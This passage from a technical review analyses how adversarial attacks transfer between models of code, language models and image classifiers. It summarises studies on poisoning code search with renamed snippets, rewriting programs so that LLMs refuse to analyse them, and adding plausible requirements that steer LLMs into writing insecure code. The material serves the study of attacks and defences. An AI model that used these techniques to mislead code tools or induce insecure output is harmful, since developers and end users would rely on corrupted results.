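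Putting an altered snippet first in the ranking is a closer equivalent, and the published results give a lower limit on how often this happened. Only an altered snippet can have displaced the correct one from first place, since all the others kept their scores. On Nomic-embed-code, the share of Python queries with the correct snippet in first place fell from 73.8% to 3.0%, so an altered snippet must have come first for at least 70.8% of the queries. For C++ queries, the share fell from 80.0% to 45.6%, which gives a minimum of 34.4%.

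These are strict successes, but the attacker had about 50 snippets aimed at each query and needed only one to rank first. With five snippets per query, one of them still ranked first for at least 62% of the Python queries on Nomic-embed-code. An attack on a classifier with a single finished program gets only one attempt.

The shared-corpus test comes closer to allowing one attempt per target. Wang and colleagues put 20 queries and 500 snippets into one collection. For each query, they attacked 50 irrelevant snippets on CodeT5+ and kept only the one that CodeT5+ rated most similar to the query. The rank score fell by 38.2 points on CodeT5+, 11.9 on OASIS and 14.4 on Nomic-embed-code.

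These losses give a rough estimate of how many attacks succeeded. When one new snippet overtakes a correct result, the query loses at most half of its full score, which lowers the average over 20 queries by at most 2.5 points. If each query's correct result was overtaken only by the snippet aimed at it, at least 16 of the 20 attacks succeeded on the surrogate, at least 5 on OASIS and at least 6 on Nomic-embed-code. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because a correct result that wasn't ranked first loses less when it is overtaken. Some targeted attacks transferred in this test, but most of those that succeeded on the surrogate probably didn't.

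When each snippet was aimed at several queries, the attack was no longer most effective on the surrogate. With five snippets aimed at four queries each, the score fell by 4.4 points on CodeT5+, 4.3 on OASIS and 5.8 on Nomic-embed-code. With only 20 queries, differences this small may be noise.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the attack one at a time. The results help show which parts made the attacker's chosen outcome transfer to other models. The table gives the average rise in similarity on Python code.

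| Version of the attack | CodeT5+ (surrogate) | Nomic-embed-code |
|---|---|---|
| full attack | 38.9 | 39.3 |
| without gradients | 30.9 | 35.4 |
| without closeness to query words | 30.9 | 22.7 |
| without the naming-style rule | 39.5 | 40.0 |

Removing either the surrogate's gradients or the closeness to query words weakened the attack on the surrogate by about 8 points. On Nomic-embed-code, removing the gradients weakened it by only 4 points, while removing the closeness to query words weakened it by almost 17.

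Without gradients, the attack mostly writes the query's words into the code, yet it achieved 90% of the full rise on Nomic-embed-code. This is more like stuffing a web page with search terms than exploiting a flaw specific to one network. Such an edit should work on any model that relies heavily on names, so its success may provide little evidence about whether models share subtler weaknesses. The same trick worked poorly on code2vec. When Yefet and colleagues gave a variable the target's own name, they reached the target only 11% of the time.

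Gradients alone did produce some transfer, though. For comparison, Wang and colleagues adapted DAMP, the gradient method of Yefet and colleagues, to code search. Names that it crafted on OASIS raised the similarity by 10.5 points on OASIS itself, 10.8 on CodeT5+ and 16.2 on Nomic-embed-code. Yefet and colleagues had found no significant transfer with the original method, but they looked for changed predictions, which are harder to achieve than a change in similarity.

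The attack also works when the query is reworded. Wang and colleagues had a language model paraphrase the queries, and about 41% of the words in the paraphrased Python queries were new. Snippets crafted for the original wording still gained 35.0 points on Nomic-embed-code, compared with 39.3 for the original queries. This suggests that renaming moved the code towards the meaning of the query as well as its words.

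Attacked snippets transferred less well to a retrained copy of the surrogate than to the other models. Wang and colleagues trained CodeT5+ further on a mixture of ordinary search data and attacked snippets, and it searched as well as before. Snippets crafted on the original CodeT5+ gained 4 points on this copy, compared with about 40 on the original. New snippets crafted on the copy gained 34.7 points on it and 29.9 on Nomic-embed-code. Sharing a design with the surrogate therefore did not guarantee transfer when the victim had been trained on attacked snippets.

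In the last test, Wang and colleagues replaced the search service with a large language model, which had to pick the function that matched a description from a set of candidates. They replaced two of the wrong candidates with snippets crafted on CodeT5+. The accuracy of GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.1-Pro fell by 14 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model and the programming language. For Python, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell from 96% to 81%.

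These snippets had a target, but the published figures count every wrong choice, so they don't show how often the language models picked a planted snippet. Without the rule about naming style, the attack worked just as well on Nomic-embed-code, but GPT-5.4-mini recovered to 93% on Python. Wang and colleagues think the odd-looking names were less convincing to a language model.

### Chosen effects in language models

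An attacker can aim for a kind of response from a language model that writes free text, even though the model has no fixed list of labels. Rao, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Acoda*, rewrote Python programs to stop language models from analysing them. They counted an attack as successful if the model either refused to analyse the program or returned a simplified version that failed the program's tests. Their search gave refusals the highest score, so refusal was in effect the target and a wrong analysis was a less specific failure.

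They searched for the best combination of edits using three models at once, and compared the results with random combinations of the same kinds of edit:

| Model used in crafting | Refusals, random | Refusals, crafted | Wrong analysis, random | Wrong analysis, crafted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 26% | 70% | 54% | 25% |
| CodeLlama | 21% | 84% | 51% | 14% |
| CodeGemma | 0% | 0% | 62% | 50% |

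On the first two models, the search mostly turned wrong analyses into refusals. The combined success rate rose by 15 and 25 points, while refusals alone rose by 44 and 63. CodeGemma never refused, and the crafted programs did worse against it than random ones. Targeting an answer that a model doesn't give can therefore reduce its ordinary errors.

Rao and colleagues then gave the crafted programs to seven other models. The combined success rate was about 70% on Gemma 3, over 60% on DeepSeek-Coder-V2, and mostly between 40% and 60% on larger models. The rate of refusal, the chosen effect, varied much more between models. GPT-4o refused in roughly 40% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 returned code for 93 of the 100 programs, so it can have refused at most 7. Most of the attack's success against it must therefore have come from wrong analyses. Random combinations of edits had already caused many failures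 on the three models used in crafting, but Rao and colleagues didn't test random edits on these seven. The combined rate therefore can't show how much of the crafting's effect transferred.

*Usability as a Weapon* adds a reasonable-sounding requirement to the description of a programming task, without changing any code. The attack succeeds if the model then writes working code with a security flaw that was absent before. The paper compares three types of requirement on four language models: new features, practical constraints such as simplicity, and flexibility that conflicts with security. The first two types can be compatible with secure code.

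| Added requirement | Success on the model it was crafted for | Success on another model |
|---|---|---|
| flexibility at the expense of security | 92–98% | over 87% (crafted on DeepSeek-V3.2) |
| a new feature | 82–86% | mostly 25–45%, at most 61% |
| a practical constraint | 56–61% | 5–16% (crafted on DeepSeek-V3.2) |

The transfer rates come from 33 tasks that all four models had originally solved securely, and a case counts as a success if any one of several requests works on the other model. Insecure code is also a much broader target than a single label. The study doesn't report how often an ordinary extra requirement would have led to the same flaws, so chance may account for more of these successes than it could in authorship attribution.

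Even so, the three types differ by more than chance alone can explain. When a request openly trades security for flexibility, any model that follows it will tend to write insecure code. The practical constraints include no instruction to write insecure code, so they work only if a particular model happens to respond to them by dropping a safeguard. At least four fifths of the requests that worked on DeepSeek-V3.2 had no such effect on the other models.

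## Mathematical accounts of the gap, and experiments on images

A classifier outputs the answer with the highest score, so an untargeted attack has to raise the score of just one wrong answer above that of the correct one, while a targeted attack has to raise the target's score above all others. This explains part of the gap between the two goals, and experiments on image classifiers help explain the rest.

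### Passing one score or all of them

Let s_k be the score that the victim gives to answer k on the original program, and Δ_k the change in that score after the edit. The correct answer is y and the target is t. An untargeted attack succeeds if

s_k + Δ_k > s_y + Δ_y for at least one wrong answer k.

A targeted attack succeeds if

s_t + Δ_t > s_k + Δ_k for every other answer k.

With K possible answers, each condition involves K − 1 comparisons. An untargeted attack succeeds if at least one of its comparisons holds, while a targeted attack needs all of its comparisons to hold. The targeted condition includes the comparison between the target t and the correct answer y, so every target match is also an error. Both conditions are exact for edits of any size.

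Here is an invented example. An attacker renames a variable in a sorting function, hoping that the victim will answer "contains".

| Name | Score before | Change | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| sort | 4 | −3 | 1 |
| indexOf | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| contains | 1 | +0.5 | 1.5 |
| escape | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The renaming puts "contains" above "sort", but the victim predicts "indexOf", whose score did not change, so the result is an error but not a target match. The same renaming would have succeeded if the attacker had chosen "indexOf" as her target. Answers that the victim already ranks high are easier targets, which fits the finding by Ozbulak and colleagues that most transferred images are classified into one of the model's top five classes.

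The number of comparisons isn't enough to produce a gap, though. Suppose the surrogate starts with the same scores as the victim, and the renaming lowers the surrogate's score for "sort" by 3 and raises its score for "contains" by 3. If a fraction a of both changes carries over to the victim, "sort" ends at 4 − 3a and "contains" at 1 + 3a. The two scores are equal at 2.5 when a is one half, while "indexOf" stays at 2. Any larger fraction makes the victim predict the target, and any smaller one causes no error, so targeted and untargeted attacks succeed equally often.

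In the table, by contrast, the whole fall of "sort" carried over but only a sixth of the rise of "contains" did, which explains the gap in this example. It seems plausible that real models behave this way. Renaming `array` removes a clue to sorting for any model that relies on names, but whether `ttypes` suggests "contains" depends on what each model has learned.

### Gradient alignment

For a small edit, gradients give an estimate of the changes. Write the edit as a vector δ and let ∇s_k be the gradient of the victim's score for answer k. Then

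Δ_k ≈ δ · ∇s_k.

The attacker has to choose δ using the surrogate. If she may make an edit of length ε, and moves in the direction that raises the surrogate's score for t fastest, the victim's score for t changes by

Δ_t ≈ ε ‖∇s_t‖ cos θ_t,

where θ_t is the angle between the two models' gradients for t. If she lowers the surrogate's score for y instead, the victim's score for y falls by about ε ‖∇s_y‖ cos θ_y. A cosine of 1 means that the gradients point the same way, and a cosine of 0 that they are perpendicular. The two cosines can differ, because two models may agree about what makes a function look less like sorting and disagree about what makes it look like "contains".

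Demontis, Melis and colleagues derived the same relation for a classifier's loss in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018). The cosine equals the loss increase from a transferred attack divided by the increase from a direct one. They analyzed classifiers with two answers, for which the untargeted and targeted goals are the same, so one cosine is enough. With more answers, each goal has its own cosine.

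They tested this on images of handwritten eights and nines, training victims and surrogates on separate sets of 5,900 images. The models included neural networks, linear classifiers and several other types. Victim-surrogate pairs with better-aligned gradients had a higher ratio of transfer error to direct-attack error. Victims with larger gradients were also easier to fool than other models of the same type, and simple surrogates usually worked better than complex ones, whose loss varied more from one training sample to another.

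### The contrast on ImageNet

Liu and colleagues were the first to study targeted transfer. They used five classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and attacked 100 images that all five classified correctly. In one set of experiments they crafted each adversarial image on a single model, and in another they crafted it on four models at once and attacked the fifth. The averages below are calculated from their published rates.

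| Crafted on | Goal | Success on the surrogates | Success on the victim |
|---|---|---|---|
| one model | any wrong label | 100% | 61–95%, average 80% |
| one model | chosen label | 100% | 0–4%, average 1.6% |
| four models | any wrong label | 100% | 94–100%, average 97% |
| four models | chosen label | 63–99%, average 81% | 11–46%, average 32% |

With a single surrogate, the untargeted and targeted attacks both succeeded every time on the surrogate itself, but after transfer the untargeted attack succeeded about 50 times as often as the targeted one. This is much cleaner evidence than the studies of code offer, because the whole gap appeared during transfer and the average size of the pixel changes was about the same for both attacks.

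Even so, 1.6% is about 20 times what chance would give if errors were spread evenly over the 999 wrong labels. Transfer also depends heavily on which target the attacker chooses. When Liu and colleagues crafted untargeted images on VGG-16, one of the five models, the other four repeated VGG-16's wrong label on 15 to 19 of the 100 images. With hand-picked targets far in meaning from the correct label, the other four gave the target on only 1 or 2. The difficulty therefore seems to come more from reaching a distant label than from getting two models to give the same wrong one.

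Untargeted attacks transferred better when the changes were larger. With a single surrogate, the rates in the table come from changes with a root mean square of about 23 brightness steps out of 255. Changes of 1 or 2 steps still fooled the surrogate every time, but the other models classified 84% to 100% of the images correctly. Larger changes did not help targeted attacks in the same way. At about 31 steps, no victim model predicted the target label more than 5% of the time.

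Crafting examples on four models cut the ratio of untargeted to targeted transfer success from about 50 to 3. An edit that raises the target class's score on all four is less likely to depend on the peculiarities of any one model. The comparison somewhat favors the targeted attack because its changes were larger, averaging about 30 steps compared with about 17 for the untargeted attack.

### Boundaries that line up

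The gradients of the five ImageNet models were almost perpendicular to one another, yet four in five untargeted adversarial images transferred. This seems hard to explain by gradient alignment, but part of the answer may be that a cosine close to 0 can still matter when the input has many dimensions. ImageNet models typically take about 150,000 numbers per image, and two random directions in that space have a cosine of about 0.003. A cosine of 0.05 is close to 0 but almost 20 times larger than that. The gradient at the original image also describes only the start of a 100-step attack.

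Liu and colleagues offered a geometric explanation. They took a photograph of an anemone fish and changed it along two directions, VGG-16's gradient and a random direction perpendicular to that gradient. In the resulting plane, all five models gave the correct label in nearly the same central region. An untargeted attack succeeds when it moves the image out of that region, so an attack that succeeds on one model will usually succeed on the others.

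The models' wrong labels matched only near the centre. Moving along the gradient, the three most similar models all gave "orange" as their first wrong label, but further out their labels differed. Depending on the model, the plane contained only 9 to 21 of the 1,000 labels, so most possible target labels did not appear in it. This helps explain why single-step gradient attacks usually failed to produce the target label even on the surrogate.

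They drew a similar plane for a targeted image crafted on four models. The fifth model also had a region where it gave the target label, with almost the same centre as the others but much smaller.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, measured how many separate directions lead to an error. Their method starts from a simple limit. Let g be the gradient of the loss, scaled to length 1, and let r₁ to r_n be perpendicular directions, also of length 1. Suppose that each of them follows the gradient closely enough that

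g · r_i ≥ α.

The squares of these products add up to at most 1, so nα² ≤ 1 and there are at most 1/α² such directions. If α = 0.2 is enough to cause an error, there are at most 25.

On two simple networks trained to read handwritten digits, an average of 44 perpendicular directions per image fooled the surrogate, and 25 of these also fooled the victim. Random mixtures of an image's directions fooled the surrogate 99% of the time and the victim 89%. With two convolutional networks, a design better suited to images, only 2 of the 15 directions that fooled the surrogate transferred, though random mixtures still fooled the victim 63% of the time.

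Tramèr and colleagues also measured how far an image had to move before a network's answer changed. In the direction of the attack, the average distance was 1.64, and the two networks' boundaries were only 0.32 apart. The attack moved images by 5, well past both boundaries. Overshooting is safe for an untargeted attack, because almost any point beyond the boundary will do, but it is riskier for a targeted attack, because the target's region may be small and lie elsewhere in the victim network. The claim about targeted attacks is an inference, since the experiments were all untargeted.

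The decision boundaries of two models don't have to be close together. Tramèr and colleagues also built a variant of the digit data on which attacks failed to transfer between a linear and a quadratic model, although the models were vulnerable to attacks made directly on them.

### Features that models share

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019) explains why separately trained models might have similar boundaries. It argues that data contain "non-robust features", patterns that help predict the correct label but that a small change to the image can reverse. Models trained on different samples of the same kind of data tend to learn the same patterns, so an attack on one of these patterns works on every model that learned it. To test this, the researchers trained several network designs on images in which only non-robust features were useful for predicting the label.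 As they expected, attacks transferred better to the designs that learned more from these images.

The explanation applies to both kinds of attack, but a targeted attack must meet an extra condition to transfer. An untargeted attack may transfer just by disturbing a pattern the victim uses. In a targeted attack, the victim must also treat the new pattern as evidence for the same wrong label as the surrogate does.

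Waseda and colleagues found that transferred adversarial images mostly caused the same mistake on both models, and that pairs of models with more untargeted transfer also tended to share more mistakes. But some images caused different mistakes even on similar models, whatever the size of the change to the image. Waseda and colleagues attribute the different mistakes to non-robust features that both models use but associate with different labels.

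*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes how general non-robust features are. It compared models trained in four ways, including learning from labelled images and filling in hidden parts of an image. Non-robust features that were useful to models trained in one way were of little use to the others, and attacks hardly transferred between them. This suggests that sharing data isn't enough for attacks to transfer, and that the models must also have learned from the data in a similar way.

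### Limits on transfer for both goals

*TRS* (2021) derives upper and lower limits on how often attacks can transfer. It counts an attack as transferred only if both models classify the original correctly and the edited version succeeds on both. For either goal, the probability of this is at most

(L₁ + L₂) / (m − εB(1 + √((1 + c)/2)) − βε²).

L₁ and L₂ are the two models' average losses on ordinary inputs, and ε is the maximum length of the edit. B is the maximum length of the gradients, c is the highest cosine between the two models' gradients, and β limits how quickly a gradient can change as the input changes. The limit holds only if the denominator is positive, which requires a small ε.

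The attacker's goal affects the limit mainly through m, the lowest loss that either model has for an answer the attacker would accept. A low loss means the answer is already plausible under the model. A targeted attacker accepts only t, while an untargeted attacker accepts any wrong answer. Over the same inputs, m is therefore no higher for the untargeted attack than for the targeted one, so the untargeted limit is at least as high.

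For example, suppose both average losses are 0.1 and the two terms subtracted from m add up to 1. If m is 2 for the most plausible wrong answer and 4 for the target, untargeted transfer can be at most 0.2/1 = 20% and targeted transfer at most 0.2/3 = 6.7%. Because these are only upper bounds, the actual untargeted rate could still be lower than the targeted one. The formula is consistent with the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer but doesn't prove that there must be one.

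*TRS* also shows that attacks can transfer between models with perpendicular gradients, which is consistent with what Liu and colleagues found. If the gradients change abruptly, two models' boundaries can run close together even though their gradients are perpendicular almost everywhere. In an experiment on small colour photographs, the researchers trained a group of models to have dissimilar gradients, and the group's accuracy under one strong direct attack was 0%. When they also trained the models to respond more smoothly to changes in the input, accuracy under the same attack rose to 50.5%.

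### How later attacks narrowed the gap

Targeted transfer from a single surrogate almost always failed at first, but by 2020 Inkawhich and colleagues had reached a match rate of 29%, also with 1,000 classes, by attacking the surrogate's internal features instead of only its final output.

The choice of loss also matters. Liu and colleagues minimised −log p_t, where p_t is the surrogate's probability for the target. The derivative of this loss with respect to the target's score is p_t − 1. Once the surrogate gives the target a probability of 99%, the gradient is only about a hundredth of its full strength, and further steps achieve little. Their loss stopped falling after about 100 steps. If an attack raises the target's score directly, its gradient doesn't shrink in this way, so it can run for longer and keep increasing the target's lead. Later targeted attacks on images raised the score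 directly and ran for more steps.

A larger lead on the surrogate leaves more room for losses in transfer. In the invented example, only a sixth of the rise in "contains" reached the victim, so the attacker would have to raise it by more than 6 on the surrogate, instead of 3, to lift it above "indexOf" on the victim. Demontis and colleagues likewise crafted images that their surrogates misclassified as confidently as possible, because such images tend to transfer better than ones that barely cross the decision boundary.

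The choice of surrogate can also improve transfer. Adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples with their correct labels, makes the model more robust to small changes in its input. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) found that attacks crafted on such models transfer better, and targeted attacks much better. The improvement is largest when the surrogate is only slightly robust, and shrinks as robustness increases further.

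*A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* (2021) reports the same improvement for targeted attacks, including attacks from convolutional surrogates on transformers. It attributes the improvement to shared features, because each slightly robust network relied on features that overlapped with those of every ordinary network tested, while two ordinary networks often had few features in common. If this explanation is right, tests with ordinary surrogates made targeted transfer look harder than it is.

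Targeted transfer between image classifiers is now well established. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found strong evidence that pixel changes crafted to produce a chosen class can transfer. Changes made directly to a network's internal vectors fooled that network but had little or no effect on others. Networks receive the same pixels as input but represent them in different internal coordinates.

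Recent large comparisons are less informative about the gap because they leave out targeted attacks. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested untargeted transfer from 8 surrogates to 16 larger victims. The table shows the victims' average accuracy, so lower figures mean better transfer.

| Surrogates | Adversarially trained victims | Ordinary victims |
|---|---|---|
| adversarially trained | 13.2% | 26.6% |
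| ordinary | 48.1% | 32.9% |

Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026), in *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, compared nine attacks across 181 models and agree only in part with Awad and colleagues. Robust surrogates were slightly better against robust victims, but ordinary surrogates were much better against ordinary victims, lowering accuracy on ImageNet by 25 points more than the best robust surrogate did. The size of the allowed changes may be one reason for the disagreement. Fenaux and colleagues let each pixel change by up to 4 steps out of 255 on ImageNet, while Awad and colleagues allowed 16. The two studies' surrogates may also have differed in robustness.

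Neither study measured the benefit of robust surrogates for targeted attacks, so these results don't contradict it. But they suggest that the benefit depends on the victim and on the size of the edit, so it can't be assumed for every attack.

Most of these experiments probably overstate how well attacks would transfer in practice. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer* points out that researchers usually test transfer between models trained on the same dataset, and that a real attacker may not have the victim model's training data.

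### Which steps depend on small changes

The score comparisons at the start of this section apply to code without any adjustment, because they make no assumption about the size or kind of edit. Several of the other arguments rely on changes that can be as small as the attacker likes:

- **Estimating scores from gradients.** The estimate Δ_k ≈ δ · ∇s_k is reliable only for small steps, which is why DAMP has to run the model after each renaming to check the result.
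- **Following the surrogate's gradient.** An image can move in almost any direction, while a programmer has to choose from a list of names and statements. Models may also turn the same name into different vectors, so the angle between their gradients need not have a clear meaning.
- **Overshooting the boundary.** An attacker can make the same change to an image stronger until it crosses the victim's boundary too. A renaming has no adjustable strength, though she can rename more variables or insert more code.
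- **Mixing directions.** A mixture of two pixel changes is another image, but an attacker can't mix two names.
- **The upper limit in *TRS*.** This needs a small ε, and for a renamed variable the denominator may well be negative, in which case the formula gives no limit.

For code, comparing models edit by edit makes more sense. For each permitted edit, a researcher could record how much it raises the target's score on the surrogate and on the victim. The attacker picks an edit that produces a large rise on the surrogate, so the researcher should check whether the edits that rank high there also rank high on the victim. Repeating the comparison for the fall in the correct answer's score would show whether lowering that score transfers better than raising the target's.

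Gradients can still be useful when inputs are discrete. Demontis and colleagues also attacked malware detectors that describe each Android app by 5,000 yes-or-no features, such as whether it requests a certain permission. The attacker could add up to 30 features per app but could not remove any. The main findings about gradients held there too. But each of these features can be changed independently, which is simpler than replacing a name throughout a program.

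*TRS* includes another result that needs no gradients. Suppose that each model errs on at most a share r of ordinary inputs. Let ρ be the total variation distance between ordinary and attacked inputs, the largest difference in probability that the two groups give to any set of inputs. It is 0 if their distributions are identical and 1 if they have nothing in common. The two models then disagree on at most

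2r + ρ

of the attacked inputs. If the surrogate outputs the target on 90% of them, r is 5% and ρ is 20%, the victim must output the target on at least 60%. The same subtraction applies to untargeted success, so an attack whose results look like ordinary inputs should transfer well for both goals.

For a sorting function with a variable called `ttypes`, ρ is probably close to 1 because such programs rarely occur naturally, in which case the result guarantees nothing. ρ could be lower when the attacker rewrites a program in another programmer's style. A lower ρ would be consistent with the 52% success rate of impersonation through a substitute, although Quiring and colleagues did not measure how closely their rewritten programs resembled ordinary ones.

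## What code models share, and which edits carry across

Image classifiers given the same picture start from the same pixels, but two models of code may split the same program into different units before turning each unit into a vector. An edit crafted on one model can lose its effect on another at this step, before the second model analyses the program.

### Whole names, characters and word pieces

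Code2vec treats a variable name as one unit. It learned a separate vector for `ttypes`, the name that made it label a sorting method "contains", from the training methods in which that name appeared. The graph networks GGNN and GNN-FiLM read a name letter by letter instead of looking it up in a list, using filters that respond to short runs of characters. Transformers, the design behind current language models, usually split a name into word pieces from a fixed vocabulary.

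| What the model reads | `ttypes` | `scsqbhj` |
|---|---|---|
| whole names (code2vec) | one vector, learned for this name | probably "unknown", like any unfamiliar name |
| characters (GGNN, GNN-FiLM) | "types" with an extra letter | a string crafted to affect the filters |
| word pieces (transformers) | perhaps `t` and `types` | several short fragments |

The string `scsqbhj` made GGNN fill a blank with the wrong variable. Code2vec probably doesn't have this string in its vocabulary and would replace it with the symbol for unknown names, so the particular letters would make no difference. The renaming might still cause an error, but the attacker could no longer choose which one. Differences in how models encode names should therefore reduce targeted transfer more than untargeted transfer.

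This is an inference, and the existing models don't allow a direct test because code2vec names Java methods, while the two graph networks fill blanks in C#. A string from either task has no obvious target in the other.

Sharing an input scheme is evidently not enough for attacks to transfer between models. GNN-FiLM and GGNN both read characters and learned from the same data, yet Yefet and colleagues found no significant transfer between them. Two models also don't need the same tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, for attacks to transfer. In the code-search experiments of Wang and colleagues, the names crafted on CodeT5+ worked on both Nomic-embed-code and Voyage-code-3, which have much larger vocabularies. Attacks also transferred in both directions between CodeT5+ and OASIS, although CodeT5+ usually treats an underscore as a separate token and OASIS usually attaches it to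 the piece that follows.

The size of the effect carried over too. Across 10,000 Python pairs of query and snippet, with CodeT5+ as the surrogate, the rise in similarity on CodeT5+ had a correlation of 0.62 to 0.64 with the rise on each of the other models. With OASIS as the surrogate, the correlation was 0.76 to 0.88. Some of this correlation may come from the snippets rather than from anything the models share, since a snippet with many variables gives the attacker more to rename, whichever model she uses.

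One of Wang and colleagues' examples suggests why names built from word pieces still work on a model with a different tokenizer. For the query "fastest way to load data", a variant of their attack renamed the function `write_fits` to `preloadfastrab`. Similarity to the query rose from 0.26 to 0.49 on CodeT5+ and from 0.02 to 0.28 on Nomic-embed-code. The new name is nonsense, but it contains "load" and "fast", and a different tokenizer may well recover those words or something close to them. The name `scsqbhj` contains nothing comparable. But the code-search tests compare one vocabulary of word pieces with another, so they don't show that a name chosen for a model that reads whole words would also work on one that reads characters.

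### Rare names

A model that stores a vector for each name starts training with random vectors and adjusts a name's vector only when that name comes up. After training, the vector is

v = r + d,

where r is the random start and d is the sum of the adjustments. For a common name, d is large and reflects how programmers use the name. For a name that occurs a handful of times, v may be little more than r, and r is different in every training run. If such a name pulls a model towards "contains", the pull may be an accident of that run.

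In *STRATA*, Springer, Reinstadler and O'Reilly (2021) measured how far word vectors move during the training of code2seq, a model that predicts function names. code2seq splits identifiers into words at capitals and underscores and writes the predicted name one word at a time. About 90% of its word vectors were virtually unchanged by the end of training. Differences in word frequency help explain this, since some words occur once in the largest of the paper's Java datasets and others occur more than 100 million times.

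Searching a large vocabulary makes such accidents more likely to matter. The smallest Java dataset has about 72,000 words, so 90% is roughly 65,000. Suppose each of these words has a pull towards the target, drawn afresh for every model from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The strongest of the 65,000 pulls will typically be a little over 4. An attacker with access to the surrogate can look for that word, but its expected pull on a separately trained victim is 0.

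This problem affects untargeted attacks less, because removing a familiar name such as `array` may be enough to cause an error, whatever name replaces it.

Some of Springer and colleagues' results fit this account. They scored code2seq by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a predicted name for containing the right words and no others. On the model trained on the largest dataset, renaming one variable to a random word from the whole vocabulary lowered F1 from .608 to .536. A word chosen for its influence did no more damage, lowering F1 to .542. Most of the damage to this model therefore seems to come from losing the old name. On the other three datasets, though, the chosen words lowered F1 by .02 to .04 more than random ones.

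Springer and colleagues instead expect rare words to have little influence on predictions, partly because their vectors hardly move during training and so carry little information. That may be true of the average rare word, but a gradient search looks for the ones that do influence predictions.

Yefet and colleagues had a similar concern about rare names. As a possible defence, they retrained code2vec with smaller vocabularies, reasoning that frequent names get more stable vectors. Neither group tested the explanation directly by comparing how strongly the same rare name affects predictions in two separately trained models. A simple experiment would be to train code2vec twice from different random starts, craft adversarial names on one copy and try them on the other.

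Rarity alone may not determine whether a name transfers between models. A name that occurs only ten times, always in methods called "escape", could move in the same direction in every training run. The success of attacks on code2vec that use plain word counts suggests that some names do this.

### Frequent words and shared training data

Springer and colleagues used the same observation to build an attack that needs no gradients. More frequent words have longer vectors, up to a point, but vectors are shorter for the most common words, which appear everywhere and so distinguish little. They found this pattern in code2seq and in a recurrent network that uses a simpler representation of the code. Words with long vectors have the most effect on the output.

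The attack, called STRATA, picks a random local variable and renames it to one of these influential words, repeated five times. Code2seq adds up the vectors of the first five words in a name, so the repetition makes the name's vector five times as long as the single word's. An attacker with access to the model can choose from the words with the longest vectors. An attacker with only a collection of Java code can choose from its most frequent words instead, which works almost as well.

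Springer and colleagues also tested whether words chosen from one model worked on another. They trained three copies of code2seq on non-overlapping Java datasets of different sizes. Every attack in the table repeats a word five times. The table shows F1, so a lower figure means a more damaging attack.

| Model attacked | No edit | Random words | Words from small model | Words from medium model | Words from large model |
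|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| small | .369 | .310 | .214 | .253 | .290 |
| medium | .564 | .492 | .359 | .349 | .433 |
| large | .608 | .488 | .373 | .361 | .358 |

Words chosen from either of the other two models were nearly as effective against the large model as its own. Words from the large model were much less effective against the small one, barely beating random words. The large model's list is six times as long as the small model's, so it may include many words that have less effect on other models.

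The random words, which serve as a control, changed the large model's prediction 77% of the time, compared with 86% for words with long vectors. Most of the changed predictions therefore did not require a specially chosen word, much as in the untargeted transfer experiments on comment writing.

STRATA also has an even simpler targeted version. The attacker renames the variable to the word she wants in the predicted name, repeated five times. Target words with long vectors appeared in the output 37% to 59% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 36% to 53% for frequent words and only 1% to 4% for words drawn from the whole vocabulary. Success also varied between individual words, with 71% for "redaction" and 16% for "ixor".

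These rates are generous because the target only has to appear somewhere in the predicted name. Springer and colleagues did not separately test whether targeted attacks transfer, but the edit for a given target is the target word itself, so it is the same for every model. Its success on three models trained on different code suggests that all three learned to connect a word in a method's body with the same word in its name. It is less clear whether a model of another design would do the same, since the same edit mostly failed on code2vec.

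Springer and colleagues then attacked a code2seq model that had learned to resist gradient-based attacks through adversarial training.

| Model | No edit | Gradient attack | STRATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | .363 | .243 | .212 |
| trained against gradient attacks | .367 | .342 | .240 |

Adversarial training cut the loss from gradient attacks from .120 to .025, but the loss from STRATA only from .151 to .127. This may be because gradient attacks exploit peculiarities that a model can unlearn, whereas STRATA uses words that the model relies on for its ordinary tasks. It may also be because models often fail on kinds of edits that were absent from their training, and the adversarial training probably didn't include STRATA's names, which repeat one word five times. A fairer comparison would be to train a model on STRATA's names and check whether its ordinary accuracy suffered.

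The three Java datasets have no examples in common, so the models can't have learned the same associations from the same files. The models probably share the vocabulary of Java programmers, as Springer and colleagues suggest. Sharing training files doesn't guarantee transfer, as the two graph networks showed. More overlap isn't always better for the attacker either. Yang and colleagues note in their survey that the SCAD attack on authorship classifiers worked best when the surrogate shared 90% of the victim's training data rather than all of it.

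### Shared encoders

Many models of code are now built from the same public encoders. A developer takes an encoder such as CodeBERT, a network trained on large amounts of unlabelled code to turn programs into vectors, and trains it further on labelled examples of a specific task. An attacker who knows nothing about the finished model can still download the encoder.

Yang, Fan and colleagues (2024) studied this situation in *Exploiting the Adversarial Example Vulnerability of Transfer Learning of Source Code*. Their attacker has a public encoder but cannot query the victim or access its training data. Their method, CodeTAE, applies several kinds of semantics-preserving change and chooses new names with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly selects, recombines and alters the most promising candidates. The attacks succeeded 30% to 80% of the time on three classification tasks, even though the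 victims differed from the surrogate in both architecture and training data.

Success here presumably means any wrong label. An attacker who doesn't know the victim's task can't choose a target label. She can only try to edit the program so that the encoder's vector for it differs from the original's, and hope that this changes the victim classifier's label.

The survey offers a reason why this might work across architectures. Studies that train small classifiers on a network's internal vectors have found information about words and syntax in the middle layers. Yang and colleagues argue that these features are common to different programs and that attacks aimed at them transfer well. If so, disturbing them could harm almost any classifier that a developer adds later. Producing a chosen label would be harder, because the developer's training determines which vectors lead to which label. An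 attacker who had a program with the desired label could try to imitate its internal vector, but CodeTAE does not do this.

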